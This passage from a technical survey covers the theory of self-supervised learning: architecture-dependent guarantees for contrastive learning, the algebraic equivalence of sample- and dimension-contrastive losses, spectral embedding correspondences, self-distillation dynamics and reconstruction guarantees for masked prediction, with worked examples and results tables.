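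A two-coordinate version of the hypercube shows how this works. The first coordinate determines the class, and the alteration scales the second by $t$. The four inputs give four disconnected sets of views. Views of $(1,1)$ fill the segment from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and views of $(1,-1)$ fill the segment just below it. A linear function that is constant on the upper segment must ignore the second coordinate, so it takes the same value on the lower one. The two segments therefore form one group for a linear encoder. On this group, the linear function $g(x)=x_2$ has $Q=\tfrac16/\tfrac23=0.25$, so $\beta=0.25$. A flexible network can compute the sign of $x_2$, for which $Q=0$, so the assumption fails.

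The theorem concerns an encoder $\hat f$ that minimises a variant of the spectral loss within its class, with $d=M$. If the groups have probabilities between $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$, and the class label is constant on each group, then

$$\min_W\;\mathbb E\,\big\|W^\top\hat f(x)-e_{y(x)}\big\|^2\le\frac{\omega}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}-\omega},$$

where $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. In the two-coordinate example $\omega=0$, so two dimensions are enough for a perfect probe. With ten equal groups, $\omega=0.001$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bound is 0.01. As in the proof of the spectral bound, it follows that the probe misclassifies at most 2% of the views.

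A second theorem counts eigenfunctions (the stable features of the two-view operator) instead of groups, and only those the network can compute. In the hypercube with 50 coordinates, ten of them useful, a linear encoder can distinguish $2^{10}=1{,}024$ groups but can compute only ten of these eigenfunctions, so $d=10$ suffices. HaoChen and Ma prove that if the network can compute any function, then at every dimension up to $2^{49}$, about $5.6\cdot10^{14}$, some minimiser of the loss is useless for this task.

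More flexible architectures can serve more tasks but need more dimensions. In the same example, a one-layer network with ReLU activation needs 1,024 dimensions, but the class can be any function of the ten coordinates. Convolutional networks can need fewer dimensions than fully connected ones when the informative part of the input can appear at any position. If that part consists of ten consecutive coordinates out of 50, then 1,024 dimensions suffice for a convolutional network, while a fully connected one can fail at any dimension below 25,600.

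HaoChen and Ma tested the assumptions on CIFAR-10 by training networks to find $M$ uncorrelated features that are as stable as possible. The table gives the remaining instability, which is near zero if the network can divide the data into $M$ well-separated groups.

| $M$ | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Wide ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| 30 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
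| 100 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.340 | 0.389 |

All four networks can form ten fairly separate groups and none can form 300, which agrees with the theory. But the same pattern would appear if the photographs themselves formed only a few well-connected groups, as the original spectral theory assumes. The differences between networks are better evidence that architecture matters, since the images were the same for all four. HaoChen and Ma call the measurement a crude surrogate because it does not directly check whether the network can split the groups.

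The theorems also require $d$ to equal the number of groups or features. With a larger $d$, the representation may include wrong features and still miss some of the right ones. Real networks use far more dimensions than there are classes, and HaoChen and Ma leave this case open. They also leave open how to extend the theory to InfoNCE and how to account for the optimiser, which mattered for the two-layer network in the hypercube.

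### Architecture in the guarantees of 2025 and 2026

Recent theorems for InfoNCE do account for the encoder class, but they include a restricted class as a source of error. In *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, Lin and Mei (2025) bound the downstream error using the error that the augmentations cause on the task and the square root of the information that $f(x)$ loses about the other view. They bound this lost information by a generalisation error plus an approximation error, which is the gap between the best loss in the encoder class and the best loss of any similarity function. A more expressive class has a smaller approximation error, but in the hypercube example the less expressive class is the one that works.

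The hypercube also shows that the amount of information lost is not enough to identify a good encoder. Two views of an input share 50 bits, the 50 signs. An encoder that outputs the ten useful signs and one that outputs ten useless signs both keep 10 bits and lose 40. Lin and Mei's theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the ratio $\Pr(x,x')/(\Pr(x)\Pr(x'))$ stays above a positive constant. For disjoint views, the ratio is zero whenever $x$ and $x'$ come from different inputs.

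Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning*, study how well an inner product of $d$-dimensional vectors can approximate InfoNCE's ideal similarity, which is the logarithm of the same ratio. They show that the error depends on how fast the singular values of this function decay, and they derive rates for deep networks. Disjoint views are again outside the theory, since the logarithm of zero is not finite. Like the earlier retrieval guarantee, their guarantee doesn't involve class labels.

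The closest recent work to the counterexample is the study of hidden factors by Zaliaduonis and colleagues. If the views leave one factor fixed, inputs that differ in that factor have disjoint views, as in the hypercube. A distorted map then has a lower loss than any faithful one. It only shrinks the varying factors slightly, which brings positive pairs closer together and barely reduces uniformity.

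In their experiments, they generated each input by applying one of five transformations to a point on an ordinary sphere. They trained a general-purpose fully connected network and an encoder with the structure of the inverse transformation. The table shows $R^2$, the share of variance in the true factors that a linear function of the representation explains.

| Transformation | All factors vary, general network | One factor fixed, general network | One factor fixed, corrected loss | One factor fixed, matched encoder |
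|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | – |

With one factor fixed, the general network mostly failed even when the transformation did nothing. The matched encoder recovered the factors almost perfectly under the ordinary loss, and did better than the general network with the corrected loss. But it had a large advantage because the researchers built it from the transformation that made the data, and nobody knows that transformation for photographs.

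A CIFAR-10 experiment compared a ResNet-18, a ViT and a fully connected network, each with about 11 million parameters. Under every set of augmentations, the ResNet had the most accurate linear probe and the fully connected network the least accurate. The gap between them was moderate with all augmentations and grew substantially without cropping. This agrees with Saunshi and colleagues' 2022 results. It is evidence that architecture matters more when the views carry less information about which inputs belong together, but it does not bound the downstream error of any of the three networks.

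## Contrasting samples and contrasting dimensions: an algebraic equivalence

Most of the theorems so far concern losses that compare an input with negatives. VICReg instead prevents collapse by keeping the coordinates of the embedding varied and uncorrelated. Garrido and colleagues showed that pushing the embeddings of different inputs apart and decorrelating their coordinates are nearly the same operation, because both act on the same matrix.

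### Two criteria and one identity

Stack the embeddings of a batch of $N$ inputs as the rows of a matrix $Z$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. Here $d$ is the length of the vector the loss acts on, with or without a projector. The row $z_i$ is the embedding of input $i$, and the column $\zeta_j$ lists the values of coordinate $j$ across the batch. The two criteria are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sam}}=\sum_{i\neq k}(z_i^\top z_k)^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{dim}}=\sum_{j\neq l}(\zeta_j^\top\zeta_l)^2.$$

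$\mathcal L_{\text{sam}}$ sums the squared off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix $ZZ^\top$, which holds the similarities between samples, so it is small when the embeddings of different inputs are nearly orthogonal. $\mathcal L_{\text{dim}}$ sums the squared off-diagonal entries of $Z^\top Z$, which is $N$ times the covariance matrix if every coordinate has mean zero. Garrido and colleagues call a method sample-contrastive if it minimises $\mathcal L_{\text{sam}}$ and dimension-contrastive if it minimises $\mathcal L_{\text{dim}}$. Both kinds also need a term that makes positive pairs agree.

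The sums of all squared entries of the two matrices are equal. Writing $z_{ij}$ for the entries of $Z$,

$$\|ZZ^\top\|^2=\sum_{i,k}\Big(\sum_j z_{ij}z_{kj}\Big)^2=\sum_{i,k,j,l}z_{ij}z_{kj}z_{il}z_{kl}=\sum_{j,l}\Big(\sum_i z_{ij}z_{il}\Big)^2=\|Z^\top Z\|^2.$$

The middle expression is a single sum over two samples and two coordinates. Grouping it by samples gives the Gram matrix, and grouping it by coordinates gives the covariance matrix. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the rows and of the columns, so separating them out gives the identity

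$$\mathcal L_{\text{sam}}+\sum_{i=1}^N\|z_i\|^4=\mathcal L_{\text{dim}}+\sum_{j=1}^d\|\zeta_j\|^4.$$

For two inputs with embeddings $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$,

$$ZZ^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Z^\top Z=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries add up to 10 in both matrices. On the left, $\mathcal L_{\text{sam}}=2$ and the diagonal contributes 8. On the right, $\mathcal L_{\text{dim}}=4$ and the diagonal contributes 6.

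### Normalisation

The criteria differ only through the lengths of the rows and columns. If all these lengths were fixed, the difference would be constant and the two criteria would have the same minimisers. The rows and columns can all have length one only if $N=d$, because the squared entries of $Z$ would have to add up to both $N$ and $d$. Garrido and colleagues give $\mathcal L_{\text{dim}}=\mathcal L_{\text{sam}}+N-d$ for this case, where the constant $N-d$ is zero.

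A more useful case has embeddings of length one and coordinates of equal length. Each column then has a squared length of $N/d$, and

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dim}}=\mathcal L_{\text{sam}}+N-\frac{N^2}{d}.$$

With $N=1{,}024$ and $d=512$, the constant is $-1{,}024$. The sample criterion is therefore at least 1,024, with equality exactly when the coordinates are uncorrelated. It cannot reach zero because 1,024 embeddings cannot all be orthogonal in 512 dimensions. With $d=8{,}192$, the constant is $+896$. The embeddings can all be orthogonal, but 1,024 samples are too few to make 8,192 coordinates uncorrelated.

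No common method fixes both sets of lengths. If the embeddings have length one, the term $\sum_j\|\zeta_j\|^4$ can lie anywhere between $N^2/d$ and $N^2$. On 1,024 ImageNet images, Garrido and colleagues found it very close to the lower limit for trained networks. It was 2,061 for a SimCLR network with $d=512$, against a limit of 2,048, and 128.2 for a VICReg network with $d=8{,}192$, against a limit of 128. An untrained network gave 361. When they fixed the lengths of the coordinates instead, the corresponding term was further from its limit, at 83,000 against 65,000 for the same VICReg network. The constant is therefore a good approximation for trained networks with normalised embeddings, and a rougher one for methods that normalise coordinates.

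### Which methods fall on which side

The spectral contrastive loss is sample-contrastive because it penalises the squared similarities of negative pairs. VICReg is dimension-contrastive because its covariance term is $\mathcal L_{\text{dim}}$ on centred embeddings, up to a scale factor. Barlow Twins (2021) is also dimension-contrastive. It computes the correlation of every coordinate of one view with every coordinate of the other, and pushes this matrix towards the identity. Its penalty matches $\mathcal L_{\text{dim}}$ only when positive pairs agree, because it correlates coordinates across the two views rather than within one.

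InfoNCE fits this equivalence only loosely, because the squared criterion is lowest when a negative pair has similarity 0, while the InfoNCE loss keeps falling as the similarity drops to $-1$. But more than two vectors cannot all be opposite to one another, and Wang and Isola's theorem implies that with many negatives the optimal distribution is uniform over the sphere. Garrido and colleagues show that the similarity of a negative pair then has mean 0 and variance $1/d$. No distribution of unit vectors has a lower average squared similarity than $1/d$, so the uniform distribution also minimises the squared criterion.

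The converse is false. On a circle, a uniform spread has an average squared similarity of 0.5, but so does an encoder that puts half the inputs at 0° and half at 90°. The squared criterion cannot distinguish them, but InfoNCE can, because at $\tau=1$ the part of its limiting loss that involves negatives is 0.24 for the uniform spread and 0.62 for the two points.

In 2022, Garrido and colleagues also trained SimCLR with the absolute value of each similarity instead of the similarity itself, which makes it properly sample-contrastive. This version reached 68.71% linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, against 68.61% for their tuned version of ordinary SimCLR. But it used almost all of its 512 embedding dimensions, while ordinary SimCLR used about 256 and a version with squared similarities used only about 64.

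### The 2022 experiments

If the two families minimise nearly the same criterion, the reported gap between SimCLR and VICReg needs another explanation. Garrido and colleagues looked for one by changing VICReg into SimCLR step by step, training each version for 100 epochs. VICReg-exp replaces VICReg's squared covariances with a softmax-style penalty like InfoNCE's. VICReg-ctr then applies the variance and covariance penalties to the transposed matrix to contrast samples. The best accuracies were 68.13% for VICReg, 68.00% for VICReg-exp and 67.92% for VICReg-ctr.

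SimCLR with its original settings reached only 66.33%. Garrido and colleagues raised this to 68.6%, closing the gap with VICReg, by giving SimCLR VICReg's larger projector, a temperature of 0.15 and a higher learning rate. They also corrected an error in popular implementations that divided the gradients by the number of devices. A small gap remained in longer training: after 1,000 epochs, a SimCLR variant that standardises each coordinate reached 72.6%, against 73.3% for VICReg. Garrido and colleagues attribute this difference to the compute needed to tune such long runs.

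Embedding size is a harder test, because dimension-contrastive methods had a reputation for needing very large embeddings. The original reported accuracy for VICReg with 256 dimensions was 55.9%. Tuning the loss weights raised this to 61.4%, and a projector with two wide hidden layers raised it to 65.0%. The table gives accuracies with that projector.

| Accuracy, % | $d=256$ | $d=1{,}024$ | $d=8{,}192$ |
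|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 65.01 | 68.06 | 68.13 |
| VICReg-exp | 65.24 | 67.86 | 67.93 |
| VICReg-ctr | 67.72 | 67.84 | 67.73 |
| SimCLR, tuned | 68.45 | 68.49 | 68.68 |

With embeddings of 1,024 dimensions or more, the methods are within a point of each other. At 256, the two that contrast samples barely change, while the two that contrast dimensions lose about three points. VICReg-exp and VICReg-ctr differ mainly in whether they apply the same kind of penalty to coordinates or to samples, so the equivalence does not hold in practice for short embeddings.

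The trained networks were otherwise alike. By a standard measure, representations were about as similar between methods as between two runs of the same method. VICReg never penalises similarities between samples, but its Gram matrix was nearly diagonal after training, as the identity suggests.

### Classical spectral embeddings

Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*, extend the comparison to older spectral embedding methods, which compute coordinates for points from a matrix of relations between them. Their matrix $G$ has one row and one column per view in the training set, and $G_{ij}$ is 1 if views $i$ and $j$ come from the same input and 0 otherwise.

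VICReg's agreement term is the sum of squared distances between related views, which equals $2\operatorname{tr}(Z^\top LZ)$, where $L$ is the Laplacian of the graph that $G$ describes. Laplacian eigenmaps, a method from 2003, minimises this quantity while requiring the coordinates to be uncorrelated with equal variance. VICReg solves the same problem if its variance and covariance terms are exactly zero. SimCLR computes a similarity matrix from the embeddings and fits it to $G$, as multidimensional scaling does.

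| Method | Classical counterpart | Aim of the classical method | Rank of the best representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Laplacian eigenmaps | Keep related points close | Up to $d$, depending on the loss weights |
| SimCLR | ISOMAP, a form of multidimensional scaling | Reproduce a table of similarities | At most the rank of $G$ |
| Barlow Twins | Kernel canonical correlation analysis | Find features that correlate across two views | At most the rank of $G$ |

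Some of these correspondences hold for modified losses. For example, the closed-form solution for SimCLR replaces the cross-entropy with a squared error and uses a similarity without exponentials. Balestriero and LeCun conclude from the difference in rank that VICReg is the safer choice when $G$ does not match the downstream task, because its representation can keep directions that $G$ does not contain. However, Garrido and colleagues' tuned SimCLR showed no such disadvantage on ImageNet.

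*Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning*, by Dai, Li and Schuurmans (2026), extends the scheme to BYOL, masked autoencoders and language models. It sorts methods by how they represent the ratio $\Pr(x,x')/(\Pr(x)\Pr(x'))$ and by the objective they use to fit it.

### Equal objectives do not supply a guarantee

Balestriero and LeCun also prove that the best representation under any of the three losses lets a linear probe fit the training labels exactly if and only if the labels are a linear combination of the singular vectors of $G$ with nonzero singular values. With ordinary augmentations, where $G$ only links the two views of each input, every labelling of the inputs meets this condition, even a random one. The representation would need at least one dimension per input to keep all of these singular vectors. With fewer dimensions, the loss does not determine which of the directions that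 are constant on each input to keep, because they all have the same eigenvalue. The theorem also concerns only the training samples, so it does not bound the error on new ones.

In the earlier example with two cats and two dogs on a circle, the probe is perfect on one encoder and at chance on the other. But both encoders have $\mathcal L_{\text{sam}}=4$ and $\mathcal L_{\text{dim}}=0$, which matches the formula for $N=4$ and $d=2$. Positive pairs agree perfectly in both, so VICReg, Barlow Twins and the contrastive losses each have the same value on both encoders.

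For any batch, permuting the rows of $Z$ rearranges the entries of the Gram matrix but leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. The shuffling argument of Saunshi and colleagues therefore also applies to dimension-contrastive methods when the views of different inputs do not overlap.

With this identity, a guarantee proved for one loss can transfer to another. Over the whole population, $\mathbb E\,[(z^\top z^-)^2]=\|\mathbb E\,[zz^\top]\|^2$, so the spectral contrastive loss can be rewritten exactly in terms of coordinates, and the bound of HaoChen and colleagues applies to that version under the same overlap assumptions. The bound doesn't automatically extend to VICReg, which has a different variance term and different weights.

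### Small batches

The identity holds within each batch, but a guarantee concerns the population, and the two criteria estimate population values differently. Suppose that 8,192 coordinates are independent with variance 1. Their true covariances are zero, but in a batch of 256 each estimated covariance has an expected square of about $1/255$, so VICReg's covariance term comes to about 32. The excess arises because $\|Z^\top Z\|^2$ includes each sample's product with itself, which gives the term $\sum_i\|z_i\|^4$ in the identity. A criterion that contrasts samples leaves these products out. The term is constant and harmless if all embeddings have the same fixed length, but VICReg does not fix their length.

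Dai and colleagues use this distinction to explain the effect of batch size. In their analysis, SimCLR's objective is consistent at any batch size if the model is well specified, while Barlow Twins and VICReg are biased at small batches. Extra negatives only make SimCLR's objective more efficient.

Sample-contrastive training has a different problem with batches, because it never compares inputs from separate batches. Suppose four inputs are split into two fixed batches of two, and both batches use the embeddings $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$. The sample criterion is zero in each batch, yet the four inputs occupy only two points when all four embeddings could have been orthogonal. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that training on fixed batches leaves the similarities of negative pairs uneven, whereas training on the full set makes them uniform.

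Recent experiments do not show a simple advantage for either family. In *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning*, Beitollahi, Setayesh and colleagues (2026) applied the same softmax loss to samples, to coordinates, and to an equal mixture of the two, and evaluated each with probes on ImageNet.

| Accuracy, % | Samples | Coordinates | Both |
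|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 64 | 60.4 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Batch of 256 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 67.2 |

Contrasting coordinates was less sensitive to batch size than contrasting samples, the opposite of what the bias argument suggests for VICReg and Barlow Twins. That argument does not apply directly here, because this loss standardises each coordinate and uses a softmax. Combining the two softmax losses worked better than using either alone, which suggests that they are not interchangeable. But all three versions shared most of their settings, and the tuned SimCLR of 2022, with batches of 2,048, was more accurate than the combination.

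In *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026) studied an anti-collapse term that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution. They compared the term's gradient on a batch with its gradient on the full dataset, and found that at small batch sizes the batch gradient could point against the full one. Computing the term's targets from the whole dataset raised average probe accuracy on natural images from 45.6% to 58.4%. A similar change to SimCLR raised accuracy on natural images only from 59.4% to 59.5%, but gained 6.6 points on two-dimensional biomedical images.

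### Self-distillation

BYOL and SimSiam penalise neither similarities nor covariances, so the identity does not apply to them. Garrido and colleagues connect the two methods to dimension-contrastive ones only informally, through analyses of linear networks whose training dynamics have a similar effect to a variance and covariance penalty.

*Contrasting the landscape of contrastive and non-contrastive learning* (Pokle, Tian and colleagues, 2022) shows how different the two losses are. In its simplest case, each input has a single active coordinate out of $d$, and a view hides each coordinate at random. The encoder is $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, where the columns of $W$ have length one, and the non-contrastive loss is $2-2\,\mathbb E\,[f(x)^\top f(x^+)]$. If $W$ has no negative entries, an input with active coordinate $j$ is represented by the column $W_j$ whenever that coordinate is visible. The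 product $f(x)^\top f(x^+)$ is then $W_j^\top W_j=1$ if the coordinate is visible in both views and 0 otherwise. With each coordinate visible half the time, the loss is $2-2\times0.25=1.5$ for every such $W$, and this is the minimum.

The minimisers therefore include the identity matrix, which recovers the coordinates exactly; a matrix with columns $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, which mixes them; and a matrix whose columns are all the same, which is complete collapse. The contrastive loss also penalises similarity between different columns. Its only minimisers are the permutation matrices, which recover every coordinate up to order.

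Pokle and colleagues call a minimum "bad" if it does not recover the true coordinates, even if a linear probe on it would succeed. For example, the matrix with columns $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ is invertible, so a probe can still separate the two inputs. With three inputs, one column can be a positive combination of the other two. A linear probe then needs an intercept to separate that input from the other two.

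Training did not reliably avoid these solutions. Pokle and colleagues generated data from ten hidden features and measured the cosine between the worst-recovered feature and its closest neuron. A contrastive loss recovered the features from a random start, and the non-contrastive loss did not. Even when the network started near the right answer, training with the non-contrastive loss moved it away unless it had a predictor or the rows or columns of its weight matrix were rescaled to length one after every update. With this good start, the cosine rose from about 0.7 to 0.87 with a predictor, and from about 0.62 to 0.85 with rescaled rows and no predictor. A predictor without a good start was not enough. These were one-layer networks on artificial data, so they do not explain why BYOL works on photographs.

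A landscape is also less informative about self-distillation than about other methods, because training does not descend it. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proves the conjecture of Grill and colleagues. For a squared-distance loss with weight decay and smooth networks whose last layer is linear, the updates of BYOL and SimSiam are in general not the gradient of any smooth function. The second derivatives of a smooth function do not depend on the order of differentiation, and the proof shows that the updates violate this symmetry for almost all data.

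Ponce and colleagues also proved that if these procedures converge, the solution is generally not collapsed. In linear networks, gradient descent on the original loss always ends in collapse, while the equilibria of the two procedures are generally stable. In their experiments with video models, however, the weights did not appear to settle over 300,000 steps, and classification accuracy rose only for a time. A downstream guarantee for self-distillation would have to describe where the updates lead, because there is no population minimiser to start from.

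## Reconstruction: guarantees for predicting the hidden part of an input

Self-distillation has no population minimiser, but reconstruction has a very simple one. Split an input into a visible part $x$ and a hidden part $x_H$. Under a squared-error loss, the best prediction of the hidden part is its average over all inputs with the same visible part,

$$\psi(x)=\mathbb E\,[x_H\,|\,x].$$

A guarantee for reconstruction has to explain why this average should reveal the class. The first explanation assumes that the visible and hidden parts share only the class. A later one assumes that different inputs sometimes have the same hidden part.

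### When the two parts share only the class

Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, assume that $x$ and $x_H$ are independent given the class, as Arora and colleagues assumed for the two views of a positive pair. Write $p_c(x)=\Pr(y=c\,|\,x)$ for the class probabilities and $a_c=\mathbb E\,[x_H\,|\,y=c]$ for the average hidden part of class $c$. Then

$$\psi(x)=\sum_{c}p_c(x)\,\mathbb E\,[x_H\,|\,x,\,y=c]=\sum_c p_c(x)\,a_c.$$

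The first equality averages over the classes. The second uses conditional independence, meaning that once the class is known, the visible part gives no further information about the hidden part. The best prediction is therefore an average of the class means, weighted by the class probabilities given $x$. If the $C$ means are linearly independent, a linear map recovers these probabilities from $\psi(x)$. A linear probe on $\psi$ can then match the best classifier that sees only $x$, even if that classifier is a complicated function of $x$.

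Suppose the inputs are cats and dogs, and the hidden part is a single number with mean 0 for cats and 2 for dogs. If the visible part makes a dog 70% likely, the best prediction is $0.3\times0+0.7\times2=1.4$, and halving it gives back 0.7. A probe that answers "dog" whenever the prediction exceeds 1 therefore agrees with the best classifier for the visible part on every input. This probe needs an intercept because two means on a line cannot be linearly independent. The prediction can also be more useful than the number it predicts. If the hidden number has noise with a standard deviation of 1, thresholding the number itself at 1 misclassifies 16% of the animals. The prediction averages the noise away, so it is exactly 0 or 2 when the visible part determines the class.

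Suppose the photographs also differ in brightness, which adds 3 or $-3$ to the hidden number, equally often for cats and dogs. The visible part also shows the brightness, so the best prediction includes it. When the class and the brightness are both clear, the prediction is $-3$ or $3$ for cats and $-1$ or $5$ for dogs, and even the best threshold misclassifies a quarter of the animals. If brightness adds only $\pm0.5$, the predictions are $-0.5$ and $0.5$ for cats and $1.5$ and $2.5$ for dogs, and the threshold at 1 still works. A nuisance shared by the visible and hidden parts does harm only when it shifts the predictions enough for the two classes' ranges to overlap.

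A richer hidden part can repair the damage. If it contains a second number that shows the brightness alone, the best prediction contains both numbers, and the probe can subtract one from the other. Lee and colleagues generalise this by adding a latent variable with $S$ possible values, such as brightness levels, and requiring independence only given the class and this variable together. The hidden part must then have at least $CS$ dimensions and must vary with every combination of class and latent value. The independence may also be approximate. The remaining dependence is

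$$\epsilon_{\text{CI}}^2=\mathbb E\,\big\|\mathbb E\,[x_H|x]-\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E\,[x_H|y,z]\,\big|\,x\big]\big\|^2,$$

where $z$ is the latent variable. With no latent variable, this is 9 in the example with brightness $\pm3$ and 0.25 in the one with $\pm0.5$.

### How many labels this saves

The guarantee concerns the excess risk, which is the mean squared gap between the output of the fitted probe and the true class probabilities. Suppose the probe uses only the $CS$ main directions of variation of the learned prediction. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess risk is then at most

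$$\sigma^2\,\frac{S}{m}+\frac{\epsilon_{\text{CI}}^2+\epsilon_{\text{pre}}^2}{\beta^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of labelled examples per class, $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the labels, $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}^2$ is the squared distance between the learned prediction and the ideal one, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the hidden part depends on the class and the latent variable.

Under exact independence, $S=1$ and $\epsilon_{\text{CI}}=0$. Every prediction is then a mixture of the $C$ class means, so the probe has to fit a function on only $C$ dimensions, however large the hidden part is. Lee and colleagues show that the probe needs on the order of $C$ labels, compared with $D$ for a linear classifier trained directly on $D$ fixed features of the input. Ignoring constants, this could reduce the number of labels from 10,000 to 10, for instance. More labels do not reduce the second term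 of the bound, and removing that error might require fine-tuning the representation.

In these theorems the representation is the prediction $\psi(x)$, while a masked autoencoder discards its decoder and keeps the encoder output $f(x)$. This difference doesn't matter if the decoder is linear, because any linear function of the prediction is then also a linear function of $f(x)$. But if the decoder is deep, the class probabilities may be linear in the prediction and not in $f(x)$.

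The assumption holds in a model of text where each document mixes $C$ topics and its words are drawn independently given the mixture. The training task is to predict the word counts of the second half of a document from the first half. Although there are infinitely many possible mixtures, Lee and colleagues show that a latent variable with only $C$ values is enough to give $\epsilon_{\text{CI}}=0$. Any downstream task that is a linear function of the topic mixture therefore needs on the order of $C$ labels.

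They also considered learning the target. Two encoders, one for each part, are trained to make their outputs agree as closely as possible while the coordinates of each output stay uncorrelated with variance 1. This is close to SimSiam, except that the constraint on the coordinates prevents collapse. If some classifier can recover the class from either part with error at most $\alpha$, the excess risk is of order $\alpha/(1-\lambda)+\sigma^2/m$, where $\lambda$ is the $C$-th largest correlation between features of the two parts. The first term has the same form as the spectral bound $10\alpha/(1-\gamma_{d+1})$, so the guarantee for prediction with a learned target resembles one for joint embedding.

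In simulations with Gaussian classes, the downstream error grew linearly with the number of classes and with $\epsilon_{\text{CI}}$, as the theory predicts. In a second experiment, a network learned to fill in the faces in American school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, using the rest of each picture. A linear model on the network's output then estimated the year of the portrait. With few labels, this method was more accurate than a linear model or an 18-layer ResNet trained directly on the visible part. The experiment doesn't test the assumption, because nobody measured how much the face and its surroundings share beyond the year.

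Lee and colleagues acknowledge that exact independence is rarely satisfied in practice. In *Towards Understanding Why Mask Reconstruction Pretraining Helps in Downstream Tasks*, Pan, Zhou and Yan (2022) also object to approximate independence, because two parts of one photograph share much information that the class does not explain. Giving the latent variable more values can absorb some of this information, but each additional value raises the number of labels needed and the dimension that the hidden part must have.

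### The mask graph

In *How Mask Matters*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022) use overlap instead of independence, as they did in their theory of contrastive learning. In *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend this account to other losses and also analyze the mask ratio, the fraction of patches hidden during training.

The mask graph has one node for every possible visible part and one for every possible hidden part. The weight of an edge is the probability that masking a random input produces that visible part together with that hidden part. The graph is bipartite, meaning that every edge joins a visible part to a hidden part. For example, suppose a dataset has four equally likely photographs and the mask always hides the right half. The photographs of a red car and a blue car have the same wheel on the right, and those of a brown dog and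 a black dog have the same paw. The left halves of the two car photographs are then two steps apart, because both have an edge to the wheel.

Zhang and colleagues treat visible parts that are two steps apart as positive pairs. Draw a hidden part, then draw two visible parts independently from those that occur with it:

$$\Pr(x,x^+)=\mathbb E_{x_H}\big[\Pr(x\,|\,x_H)\,\Pr(x^+\,|\,x_H)\big].$$

These probabilities define an augmentation graph on the visible parts, even though training never compares two visible parts. In the example, the red car's partner is the red car or the blue car, with probability 0.5 each, and never a dog.

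Reconstruction pulls these pairs together, because both visible parts must lead to the same output. Let $r(x)=h(f(x))$ be the output of the decoder, and let $\mathcal L_{\text{MAE}}=\mathbb E\,\|r(x)-x_H\|^2$, summed over the hidden patches. For a fixed hidden part, $r(x)$ and $r(x^+)$ are independent draws from the same distribution, so their expected squared distance is twice the variance of that distribution. The variance is at most the mean squared distance to any fixed point, and $x_H$ is such a point. Therefore

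$$\mathbb E\,\|r(x)-r(x^+)\|^2\le 2\,\mathcal L_{\text{MAE}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove a slightly weaker inequality, with $4(\mathcal L_{\text{MAE}}+\varepsilon)$ on the right, and their proof is longer. They compare $r(x)$ with the best copy of $x_H$ that the same decoder can produce, which has error $\varepsilon$. They then write the comparison as a product with the normalised matrix $\bar A$ of the mask graph, and use an elementary inequality to replace $\bar A$ with $\bar A^\top\bar A$, the matrix of the augmentation graph. The 2022 version assumes that $\varepsilon$ is small for every reasonable decoder, whereas the 2026 version lets it depend on the decoder. The variance argument does not need $\varepsilon$.

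A further assumption is needed to get from the outputs to the representations. The decoder might merge two distant representations into one output, so that the red and blue cars stay far apart in $f$ while both reconstructions show the same wheel. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the decoder is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant $\Lambda\ge1$ and all representations $a$ and $b$,

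$$\frac1\Lambda\|a-b\|^2\le\|h(a)-h(b)\|^2\le\Lambda\|a-b\|^2.$$

The left-hand inequality gives $\mathbb E\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2\le2\Lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{MAE}}$. For representations of length one, unrelated inputs are typically at a squared distance of about 2, so this bound is informative only if $\Lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{MAE}}$ is below 1. Ordinary training does nothing to keep $\Lambda$ small, and the loss stays above zero because the visible patches never completely determine the hidden ones.

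Two different photographs also hardly ever share exactly the same hidden part, which consists of 147 patches with the usual 196 patches per image and a mask ratio of 75%. In a real training set, almost every visible part is therefore paired only with itself, and the inequality holds trivially. The argument extends to hidden parts that are similar, because by the triangle inequality the distance between them adds to the bound on the distance between the outputs. But how many photographs of the same class are linked in this way has to be measured, as with the augmentation graph of contrastive learning.

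### Predicting words and image codes

BERT, a language model from 2018, predicts hidden words, and BEiT does the same for images after a separate network has converted each patch into one of a fixed list of codes. Both choose the hidden token, a word or a code, with a softmax classifier. For a hidden token $t$ with weight vector $w_t$, the loss is

$$-f(x)^\top w_t+\log\sum_{t'}e^{f(x)^\top w_{t'}}.$$

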